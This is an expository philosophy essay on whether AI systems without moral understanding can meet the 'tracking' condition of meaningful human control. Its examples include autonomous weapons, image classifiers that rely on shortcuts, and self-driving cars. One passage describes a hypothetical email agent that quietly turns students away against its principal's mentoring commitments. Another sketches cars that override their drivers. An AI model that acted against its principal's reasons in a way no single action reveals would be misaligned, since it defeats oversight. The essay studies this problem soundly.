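# Can AI systems that lack moral understanding meet the tracking condition for meaningful human control?

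## Human control, responsibility and the two conditions

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system here is a machine that carries out a task without further instruction once started, such as a self-driving car or a drone that picks its own targets. The idea comes from diplomacy over weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work this out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They derived two conditions, tracking and tracing, from an existing account of when people are responsible for their own actions. Tracking is a requirement on the machine itself, and critics think no machine can meet it.

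### The responsibility gap

When a machine does harm, people usually hold the operator responsible if it worked as its maker specified, and the maker if it had a flaw. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explained this practice in terms of control. The operator learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, so control and responsibility pass from the maker to the operator.

Machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility. Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that changes its gait to improve its performance and learns by trial and error that galloping saves battery power. One day it gallops through the apartment, runs into a small child and injures the child. No engineer programmed the gallop, and the parents who switched the robot on could not have foreseen it. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class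 of machine actions to be responsible for them, and he called this the responsibility gap.

One could answer that the maker chose to sell a robot that rewrites its own gait for use in homes with children. In a footnote about a learning elevator, Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such elevators without proper warning, but he set this aside as a different point. It is much more important in the tracing condition, described below. Matthias took his premise, that a person must have control "in a suitable sense" to be responsible, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later turned to Fischer and Ravizza's theory to look for a way to close the responsibility gap.

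### How control came to need an adjective

Autonomous weapons made the problem urgent. Most parties to the debate define them as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) that if such a weapon strikes the wrong people, the commander, the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed it can each argue that their role was limited and the machine was unpredictable. A court may then find that none of them had the intent, knowledge or recklessness that an international crime requires.

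The phrase "meaningful human control" gained its place in this debate through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy from a British non-governmental organisation. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Two years earlier, though, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. "Human control" was elastic enough to cover a great deal, since someone always sets some parameters of a mission. Article 36 therefore called for meaningful control over each individual attack and listed what that involved at a minimum:

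- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for picking a target, the objectives and the weapon's effects.
- A person must take a positive action to start the attack.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control", although Amoroso and Tamburrini cite an earlier use in an article on robotic warfare from 2001 or 2002. They say governments at the UN weapons talks in Geneva took to the phrase because anyone can understand it without technical knowledge and it is vague enough for states that disagree to share. It also let diplomats discuss how much control people ought to have instead of arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. But its vagueness left lawmakers and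 engineers unsure which rules or design guidelines to draw from it.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives the standard example of control that falls short. A person sits in a room with orders to press a button, which fires a weapon, every time a light bulb goes on. The weapon fires only because the person presses the button, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences and would have pressed it even if the weapon had been pointing at a hospital. Article 36 (2015) wrote in a later briefing that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

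Distance and reliance on machines do not by themselves rule out human control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, gets all the information from sensors and computers, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot uses that information, and knowledge of the weapon and the situation, to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. They also see human control in the defensive systems, used by at least 30 countries, that shoot down incoming missiles without a button press for each target. People set the rules for these systems, decide when to switch them on, and supervise them while they run. On this view, pressing a button is not enough for control, nor is it always necessary for each target.

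### Why a theory of free will

If presence and causal influence are not enough for control, we need to know what else it requires. Designating someone as responsible by law is also insufficient. Criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked them would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

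Philosophers have long argued about control over action, mostly because it is unclear how people can be responsible for what they do if biology, upbringing and circumstance explain it. Incompatibilists think people cannot be responsible for actions explained in this way. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (in a non-political sense), claim that humans have a special power to escape such causes, while free will sceptics conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes.

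Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven needed a theory on which a machine could take over part of a decision without responsibility automatically vanishing. Libertarianism is a poor fit because it grounds responsibility in a power that only humans have, and scepticism leaves no responsibility to preserve. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume is too permissive because it requires only that an action result from the person's own desires and intentions, free of coercion. Someone who willingly pressed a button would therefore count as responsible. Present-day compatibilists require more, namely a capacity for rational control. They describe this capacity in terms of how a decision comes about, which can be examined even when part of the process runs through a computer.

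Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose Fischer and Ravizza's theory partly for practical reasons. They take no side in the wider debate about free will, and they call the theory a promising starting point whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility.

### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires guidance control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains it with two cars. In an ordinary car, a driver who wants to go right turns the wheel and guides the car to the right, but could have gone left instead. A second car has a hidden steering fault that would make it veer right even if the driver tried to go left. The driver never tries, so the fault plays no part and the car goes right just as the ordinary one did. Fischer concludes that the driver guides both cars, and that this guidance is all the control responsibility requires, even when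 the driver could not have made the car do anything else. Guidance control depends on the process that actually led to the action. Fischer and Ravizza call this process the mechanism, by which Fischer means roughly the way the action came about.

Guidance control first requires that the mechanism respond to reasons. To test this, one imagines the same mechanism in different circumstances and considers whether the person would act differently given good reasons to do so, some of them moral. Fischer distinguishes recognising a reason from reacting to it, which means choosing in accordance with it. The standard is moderate, so the person must respond to reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, but not perfectly. Someone under the influence of a potent drug through no fault of their own falls short of this standard, as does someone in the grip of a phobia. Santoni de Sio and van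 den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who stays indoors when he could rescue a person in the street at no serious risk. He accepts that he has good moral reason to go out and help, but his fear makes it extremely hard for him to act on it.

Responsiveness is not sufficient, because a manipulator could produce it. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons and adapt to circumstances quite well, and still be carrying out somebody else's plan. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add an ownership condition, which requires the mechanism to be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their decisions have effects and that others may react morally to them because of those effects, and they base these beliefs on appropriate evidence. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this way, and cannot blame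 the coin's randomness afterwards because they chose to rely on it.

### From one mind to people and machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose to treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, much as a coin can be part of how a person decides. They cite philosophers of mind who hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. The rest of their account depends on this proposal. If we accept it, we can ask the same questions about people and machine together that Fischer and Ravizza asked about a single mind.

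Reasons-responsiveness then becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. When a system doesn't meet this condition, people may still cause what it does, much as a drugged or phobic person's own mind causes their behaviour, but the rational control that grounds responsibility is missing.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Theorists of responsibility already used the idea of tracing for cases like drunk driving. At the moment of the crash the driver may be too drunk to control anything, and we hold the driver responsible because we can trace the crash back to an earlier choice to drink, made in the knowledge that driving would follow. With autonomous systems the earlier choice may be another person's, and there may be many such people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accordingly require that the system's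 actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. That person must meet both parts of a test:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of its use in the world.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

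The same person must meet both parts. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap. Matthias's robot dog would meet the condition only if one person, perhaps an engineer at the manufacturer, could see both that a self-taught gallop might hurt a child and that the parents would have a legitimate complaint against that person.

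Official procedures do not guarantee that such a person exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular battlespace, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They also cite work suggesting that people who rely on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the results. They propose training as much as law, because they want tracing to ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame after an accident.

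### Control as something to design

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also intend the two conditions as instructions for designers. They work in the tradition of value-sensitive design, which turns moral values such as privacy or human control into requirements that engineers can build into a technology and check, starting at the design stage. The reasoning is that ethical aims can still shape a product at that stage, but once it is in use they tend to influence only political and academic discussion.

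The design task covers the whole sociotechnical system, which consists of the machines, the people who make and use them, and the rules they work under. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, its makers could improve the car, or a road authority could build separate lanes so that the car never meets a cyclist. If the car sometimes needs a human driver to take over, someone has to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do so, and perhaps change how they train and obtain a licence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count all of these as ways to bring the car under meaningful human control.

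This wider view also bears on a dispute about weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replied that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures have enough control even if nobody intervenes at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, and that offices, duties and procedures are part of it. But they reject the assumption that current procedures will be enough for every future weapon, because a commander can follow every step and still not understand the machine.

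Tracing requires a person to have moral understanding. It is less clear what tracking requires. Fischer writes that his account presupposes an agent who can recognise certain reasons as moral reasons. The agoraphobic recognises such a reason but cannot react to it. A machine might do the reverse, changing its behaviour whenever the moral reasons change without recognising any of them. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about people, and it is not obvious whether their requirement still includes recognition when applied to a system that is partly a machine.

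Article 36 touched on this difficulty in 2013. The Ministry of Defence had treated proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, as a problem that would be difficult for a machine to solve. Article 36 objected that the problem has no such solution, because nobody can specify where the balance tips, and a human being has to make a moral judgment. The two conditions do not by themselves settle whether a machine that cannot understand a moral reason can respond to one, or whether human control depends on its ability to do so.

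## What it takes for a system to track a reason

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a decision-making system is under meaningful human control only if it can "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They add that this holds however many models, devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effects. A system that fails this condition is not under meaningful human control, even if it works efficiently and happens to serve a worthy goal.

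Almost any machine would count as "responsive" in a loose sense, since almost any machine reacts to something. To make the word precise, the two philosophers borrowed the idea of tracking from a theory of knowledge.

### Knowledge as tracking

Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that fit this definition but do not seem to be knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an updated case. A viewer is watching Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final and leaves the room. Rain stops play, and the channel shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match in the replay, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but the viewer does not know that Federer won.

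Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a text abridged from his book of 1981, explained what is missing in such cases. A person S knows a proposition P when four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails condition 3. If Federer had lost after the rain, the viewer would still believe that he had won.

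Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in a given situation, whether or not it is the actual one. They differ from the "if–then" of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If we read condition 3 that way, it would hold for every true proposition, whatever S believed, because its first part, "P is false", would be false. To check the subjunctive version, we imagine the situations in which P is false but which otherwise differ as little as possible from the real one, and consider what S believes in them. Far-fetched situations do not count, so a television viewer can know who won Wimbledon even though an evil demon could, in principle, have faked the whole tournament.

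Which situations are close depends on the surroundings. Nozick discusses a driver, Henry, who looks at a barn from the road in good light and believes it is a barn. Normally we would say he knows this. But with the same eyesight and the same barn, he wouldn't know it if the region were full of expertly made papier-mâché copies, because he might easily have been looking at a copy and would have believed the same thing.

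Condition 4 excludes cases that the first three conditions allow. Suppose a country's dictator is killed and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later every newspaper and broadcaster falsely denies it, and everyone who hears the denial believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. This person meets the first three conditions, but would have given up the belief if they had heard the denials. Nozick concludes that the belief is not sensitive enough to the truth to be knowledge. He says that a belief tracks the truth when conditions 3 and 4 both hold.

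### From a belief to a device

A commander may have to rely on a machine to find out whether children are present at a target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply the two conditionals to the method the commander uses. If there were no children at the target, the method would not indicate that there were, and if there were children, it would. They write that the method would "believe" that children were present, but a message on a screen would be enough.

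The machine must satisfy both conditionals. A detector that always reports "no children" satisfies the conditional about an empty target, because it never raises a false alarm, but it would miss every child. One that always reports "children present" would miss no children, but it couldn't distinguish targets with children from those without.

Adding a method is consistent with the theory. As Baumann (2008) points out in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, the conditionals cover only close possible worlds, and the theory has to relate them to the method by which someone arrives at a belief. It also helps that the theory does not require people to be able to justify what they know. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical explanations* classes it as a variety of reliabilism, on which, broadly, true beliefs are knowledge if a reliable mechanism produces them. Philosophers still dispute whether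 it is a good theory of knowledge, and Barrington argues that counterexamples are easy to find once one sees the role causation plays in it. Such counterexamples are less of a problem for the tracking condition, which uses the relation between a belief and a fact without claiming that a machine has knowledge.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with two things that have no beliefs. A tracker fund follows the stock exchange, and the mercury column in a thermometer follows the temperature of the room "in a lawlike manner". A thermometer cannot know that the room is cold, because it fails condition 2, which requires belief. But without understanding anything about heat, it satisfies mechanical counterparts of conditions 3 and 4, because the column would be shorter if the room were colder and would have its present length if the room were at its present temperature.

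The thermometer fits what they require of a machine. The behaviour of the whole system, including its human operators, must "covary" with a person's moral reasons for acting or not acting. That is, the behaviour must change when the relevant reason changes, whatever goes on inside the system. They write in a footnote that their account is demanding but does not require a system to have "any general capacity for moral understanding". The machine need not recognise moral reasons as such, which Fischer's theory requires of people.

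The comparison is limited, however, because a thermometer tracks a single physical quantity, and a known law connects its reading to that quantity. Nobody has a comparable law connecting the presence of a moral reason to anything a sensor can detect. The thermometer example therefore shows that tracking does not in itself require understanding, but it leaves open whether a machine without understanding could track moral reasons.

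### Facts and reasons

The tracking condition requires what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a dual-tracking relation. The system must track the morally relevant facts, so that people who rely on it form correct beliefs about the world. It must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people, whoever they are, and act on those reasons.

In the earlier example of children at the target, a drone must register whether they are there, in the sense given by the two conditionals, to track the facts. To track the reasons, it must also behave differently in response. The presence of children gives the commander a strong moral reason to call off the strike, so the drone should call it off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then replace the children with young men carrying explosives, who could in principle be a legitimate target. This changes the commander's reasons, so the drone's behaviour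 should change too.

In that example the reasons change because the facts do, but reasons can also change while the facts at the target stay the same. Suppose a drone is allowed to attack an empty school that an enemy uses as a weapons store, and the commanders then decide to spare all schools because the town will need them after the war. Even a perfect detector would report exactly what it did before, yet a drone that tracks the commanders' reasons would now hold its fire. If nobody can get the new decision into the drone's software in time, the drone no longer tracks their reasons, even though it registers every fact correctly.

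A drone can also fail in the opposite way, when its software contains a sound rule, such as never to fire when children are present, but its camera mistakes children for adults. Accurate sensors are therefore necessary, though not sufficient, for tracking reasons that depend on what is at the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about aircraft, many of which have crashed because of faulty sensor data.

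Whether a system tracks the facts can also depend on its users. In another footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error and can correct for it, but not for a new crew that doesn't know, even though the reading still rises and falls with the fuel. The example fits the authors' proposal to treat people and machine as one mechanism. It also means that a system can stop meeting the condition when its staff changes, even if the machine stays the same.

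Their military example comes from the Falklands War of 1982. As they tell it, the Royal Navy's Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, classified an incoming Exocet anti-ship missile as friendly because it was French-made, although Argentina had launched it. The system responded to the missile's type, which usually went with being friendly, rather than to whether this missile was friendly. It therefore also failed to track the commanders' reasons, which were to shoot down enemy missiles and not simply missiles with certain material features.

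The historical record does not support this story. In Hansard (1983), the official record of the British Parliament, a defence minister calls allegations that the computers on HMS Sheffield took the Exocet for a friendly missile "without foundation". Goalkeeper cannot have been involved, because the Royal Navy first ordered it in May 1984, after the attack, according to an answer in Hansard. In Hansard (1987), another minister still expects it to enter service "shortly". The example is best read as imaginary, but it still clearly illustrates how a system can track a property that usually accompanies the relevant one, and fail when only one of the two is present.

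### High accuracy and the wrong property

A well-known image classifier had the same fault by design. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to see whether people would notice a bad classifier, so they trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the program labelled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The ten predictions shown to people included two mistakes, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven overstate the classifier's accuracy when they say it "unfailingly" gives the right answer on new pictures.

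Such a program can do well on an ordinary test. Suppose the test has 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of huskies. The wolves stand in snow in 475 of their photographs and on grass in the other 25. The huskies stand on grass in 475 of theirs and in snow in the other 25. A program that looks only for snow gets 475 wolves and 475 huskies right, for a score of 95%.

We can test the program by making two separate edits to each of the 1,000 original photographs. When we replace the animal with one of the other kind and leave the background alone, the right answer changes but the program's answer never does. When we keep the animal and swap snow for grass or grass for snow, the program's answer changes every time, even though the right answer is still the same. The program therefore fails every counterfactual test, despite being 95% accurate on the original photographs.

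These two edits suggest a simple two-part measure of tracking:

- **Responsiveness** is the share of relevant changes after which the system's behaviour changes as it should.
- **Stability** is the share of irrelevant changes after which its behaviour stays the same.

The table compares the program that looks for snow with an imaginary second program that looks mostly at the animal. All the figures are invented.

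| | Looks for snow | Looks mostly at the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original photographs | 95% | 90% |
| Responsiveness (animal replaced) | 0% | 85% |
| Stability | 0% | 94% |

Someone who judged by accuracy alone would choose the program that relies on snow. But neither half of the measure is enough by itself. A program that answered "husky" to every picture would be perfectly stable but would never respond to anything. A program that changed its answer after every edit would respond when the animal changed, but also when a cloud moved.

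The measure corresponds closely to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require of a classifier that tracks wolves. The classifier should answer "wolf" when there is a wolf and not otherwise, across "a great variety of possible worlds", including ones with snow and ones with green vegetation. This requirement is stronger than Nozick's conditionals, which concern only the closest situations. The wider range makes sense for a machine that people will use in many places, since it could easily encounter a husky in the snow.

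To apply the measure to a moral case, someone must first decide which changes are relevant. For the drone, replacing adults with children at the target is relevant, and changing the colour of their clothes is normally irrelevant. But adding a red cross to the clothes may be highly relevant, because it may identify a medic. We can use the measure only to check whether a system's behaviour agrees with these decisions, not to make them.

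Real classifiers show the same gap between accuracy and tracking. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also examined a program trained to classify online discussion posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages about the two subjects. The original posts contained clues, such as author names and header information, that do not help classify other texts. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of these clues and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the new pages.

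*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines how a common type of image-recognition network tells Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Most of the features behind its answers were parts of the dog's head, but they also included grass and the tops of human heads. The researchers tested this by editing sixty pictures. Pasting in a person lowered the network's average score for "husky" from 0.377 to 0.265, although the dog was the same, while a blank patch lowered it only to 0.342. Unlike the program that relied on snow, this network did use the dog's features, but its answers were less stable than they should have been.

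### What "demonstrably and verifiably" adds

A system could in principle satisfy both conditionals without anyone being able to tell. It would still fail the tracking condition, because the words "demonstrably and verifiably" mean there must be evidence that the system responds to the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify what evidence would be enough, but the classifiers give some idea of what would not be enough.

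Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the wolf and husky predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snowy background as a possible factor in its predictions. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had led to the answer, only three students trusted the program, and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small, but even people with some training were often misled by a handful of mostly correct results. Testing a system for tracking therefore means either deliberately changing its inputs or examining what its output depends on.

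Nozick showed that someone can track a proposition without tracking everything that follows from it, so evidence that a system tracks one fact may not extend to others. Suppose a courtyard is empty, and a drone's camera would show people if any were there. The drone then tracks the fact that the courtyard is empty. This fact entails that the enemy is not hiding people there by feeding the drone an old recording. The drone does not track that, because it would still report an empty courtyard if the enemy were doing so. If such tampering is a remote possibility, the drone can still track whether the courtyard is empty. But if the enemy does it regularly, the drone is in the position of Henry among the papier-mâché barns and no longer tracks even that, a failure that peacetime tests would not reveal.

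Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give operators and users a duty to check whether a system responds to the moral reasons that apply to them, which may change over time. Designers and producers have a matching duty not to make this checking impossible or unduly difficult. A company that sold a hospital a sealed system and refused to let anyone test it would fail in this duty, even if the system worked well.

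### How much responsiveness is enough

No detector is perfect, and programs that learn from data usually give probabilities instead of certainties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such systems can still track reasons. The system has to respond to the world "in a satisfactory way", and in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be to count as tracking for a given purpose. This requirement matches the moderate standard that Fischer and Ravizza set for people.

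The two philosophers let the threshold vary with the context and give no figure for it. They argue that a service robot in healthcare should be more responsive to signs of distress than a similar robot in a shop, because healthcare is a more sensitive setting. The range of reasons a system must respond to also varies. A self-driving car must always obey the traffic rules and sometimes also respect the unwritten conventions of the road. A military robot might have to follow the laws of war, and a care robot the norms of nursing, but a self-driving car need not respond to either.

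This flexibility is reasonable, since a single figure would be either too strict for the shop or too lax for the hospital. It also leaves a difficult decision to whoever sets the threshold. Suppose a drone detects children at a target 99% of the time. In 1,000 planned strikes on places where children are present, it would go ahead with about ten. Its makers could adjust it to miss fewer children, but it would then more often report children who were not there and call off more lawful strikes. Testing the drone cannot settle how many missed children a commander may risk for the sake of an effective weapon, because that is a moral question.

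Another danger is that people will set the threshold at whatever the available machine can reach. Requiring evidence offers some protection, because showing that a system meets a demanding threshold takes a lot of testing. A system that fails once in every 1,000 cases would pass 3,000 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 consecutive passes under conditions like those of actual use. Few military operations offer so many comparable cases.

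A system can also have a high average and still fail completely on one kind of case. Suppose the 1% of children the drone misses are exactly those in wheelchairs, because its training pictures contained none. The drone is then 99% responsive to children overall but not responsive at all to children in wheelchairs, who are as strong a reason to hold fire as any other child. It would pass a threshold set for the average, which is hard to reconcile with the tracking condition, because a child in a wheelchair might easily be at the next target. A sensible threshold would therefore apply to each kind of morally relevant case separately, though this again requires someone to think of the kinds in advance.

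Without relying on an exact threshold, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that critics such as Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey seemed to be right that robotic systems of the time could not meet the dual-tracking requirement. Such systems could not follow the reasoning that international law demands about military necessity, proportionality and the distinction between civilians and combatants. They were also not flexible enough for a modern battlefield, where a weapon would have to tell civilians from soldiers and also ordinary civilians from those who appear to have joined an armed resistance.

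They concluded that a robot that could decide to attack without human supervision, in an unstructured environment, would not be under meaningful human control. They based this on argument and earlier critics' work, and reported no tests of particular weapons. But they thought that highly autonomous weapons might one day meet the condition if technology and institutions improved and people used the weapons only in the right kind of operation. They allowed that one could argue that some existing defence systems already meet it.

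## Whose reasons, and which kind of reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that brings her the military advantage she wanted. They hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition. Although it ignores some important moral reasons and many relevant features of its surroundings, it responds to the "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" of the person who deployed it and to the features she wanted it to respond to.

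Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have good reason for this verdict, since the attack was deliberate and the commander is clearly to blame. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, because otherwise people who knowingly misused machines could claim that they had lacked control.

Yet they also agreed with critics that the weapons of the time failed the condition, because those weapons could not follow the laws of war. The two judgments are consistent only if the result depends on who is using the weapon. The same weapon fails if its commander wants to obey the law and passes if its commander doesn't care, so an engineer could not discover the difference by examining the weapon.

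### What "moral" adds

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human moral reasons. If a moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, the commander's wish to gain an advantage by breaking the law is not a moral reason for the attack. Her weapon can meet the condition only if "moral" describes the subject matter, so that any motive for a morally serious decision counts as a moral reason. On that reading, the word "moral" adds nothing to the requirement that the machine carry out its user's wishes, which an ordinary rifle already meets.

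The definition also supports the opposite verdict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system must track, except that they must be human. These reasons may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator. They add that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which principles, norms and values the system should follow, and that people who accept the condition may disagree about this. Someone could therefore argue that the relevant reasons were those of the states that wrote the laws of war, and that the commander's weapon failed to track them.

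We can blame the commander without calling her motives moral reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a thief is responsible for a theft because the thief was able to respond to the moral reasons against stealing, despite acting against them. The commander had the same ability, and her judgment was part of the process that led to the attack. But in this explanation the weapon contributes very little, because all the responsiveness to moral reasons lay in her decision to launch. If she had wanted to spare the civilians after launching it, a weapon that could not tell them from soldiers could have helped only by stopping altogether.

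### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to give designers a more orderly way to decide whose reasons a system should follow. They started by observing that a single action usually has several true explanations. For example, a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the highway, but also because she wants to go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day.

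They arranged such reasons on a scale. A proximal reason, such as the intention to steer right now, is simple and close to a single action. A distal reason is a more general plan, value or norm that explains many smaller actions. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a delay before the action does not change a reason's place on the scale. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the command takes about 14 minutes to arrive, but the intention is still proximal. The scale also connects reasons with the people who typically have them. Drivers supply most of the proximal reasons, while governments supply distal ones through laws.

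A car can do well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields to pedestrians as it should, but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a real example from 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The company said he had not been watching the road as required, despite several warnings.

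The Tesla did respond to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But his wish to leave the driving to the car conflicted with his wish to reach his destination safely. The car did not serve the second wish. It did not detect the lorry, and earlier it had not detected that the driver was unable to step in, which would have been grounds for slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a more automated car could have been under more human control, because it could have kept to the driver's plan when he did not.

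AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, make such failures harder to notice. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but it turns students away disproportionately often because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. Baum and colleagues want her to write down commitments such as mentoring before the agent starts work.

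Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a simple policy that a car might follow when reasons conflict:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate it with two drivers who come upon the same wrecked car. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and is driving herself through fog. She doesn't see the wreck, so her car takes over and steers around it, because her intention to go straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John sees the wreck but wants to drive on. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the law requires him to.

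In both stories the more distal reason is also the better one. The policy would work less well in a state that ordered cars to deliver fleeing dissidents to the police. That order is more distal than a passenger's plan to reach the border, so the car would obey it. The scale measures how far a reason is from an action, not how much it ought to count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not claim otherwise. They say that other policies could give more weight to individual freedom, and that the choice of reasons to track "remains a normative question".

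### What moves people and what counts

In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that "reasons" can mean motivating reasons or normative reasons, an ambiguity that the scale does not remove. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is what actually counts for or against the action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If no rain is coming, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can make this kind of mistake by getting the facts wrong, as Alida does, or by misjudging which actions the facts support.

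Baum and colleagues agree with Veluwenkamp that this distinction cuts across the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver who is hurrying home to watch a football match might have reasons of all four types:

| | Proximal | Distal |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivating** | She wants to overtake now. | She wants to be home for kick-off. |
| **Normative** | A cyclist is beside the car. | Other people's safety matters more than the match. |

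Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples include both normative and motivating reasons. The drone that calls off its strike when children are present responds to a normative reason. The unlawful commander's weapon meets the tracking condition because it does what she wants, which is a motivating reason. Later researchers mostly wrote about intentions, goals and plans, and the ambiguity has persisted. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains tracking as recognising and executing human moral intentions, but also requires the design to reflect relevant principles, norms and values. These requirements can conflict, because a commander can easily have intentions that violate those norms.

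Veluwenkamp argued that the tracking condition must require responsiveness to normative reasons, because it takes much of its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which requires the same. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, namely the desire for a high together with the belief that the drug will provide it. A hypnotised person also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, both would have control. Fischer and Ravizza deny that the addict does, because the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as a better life.

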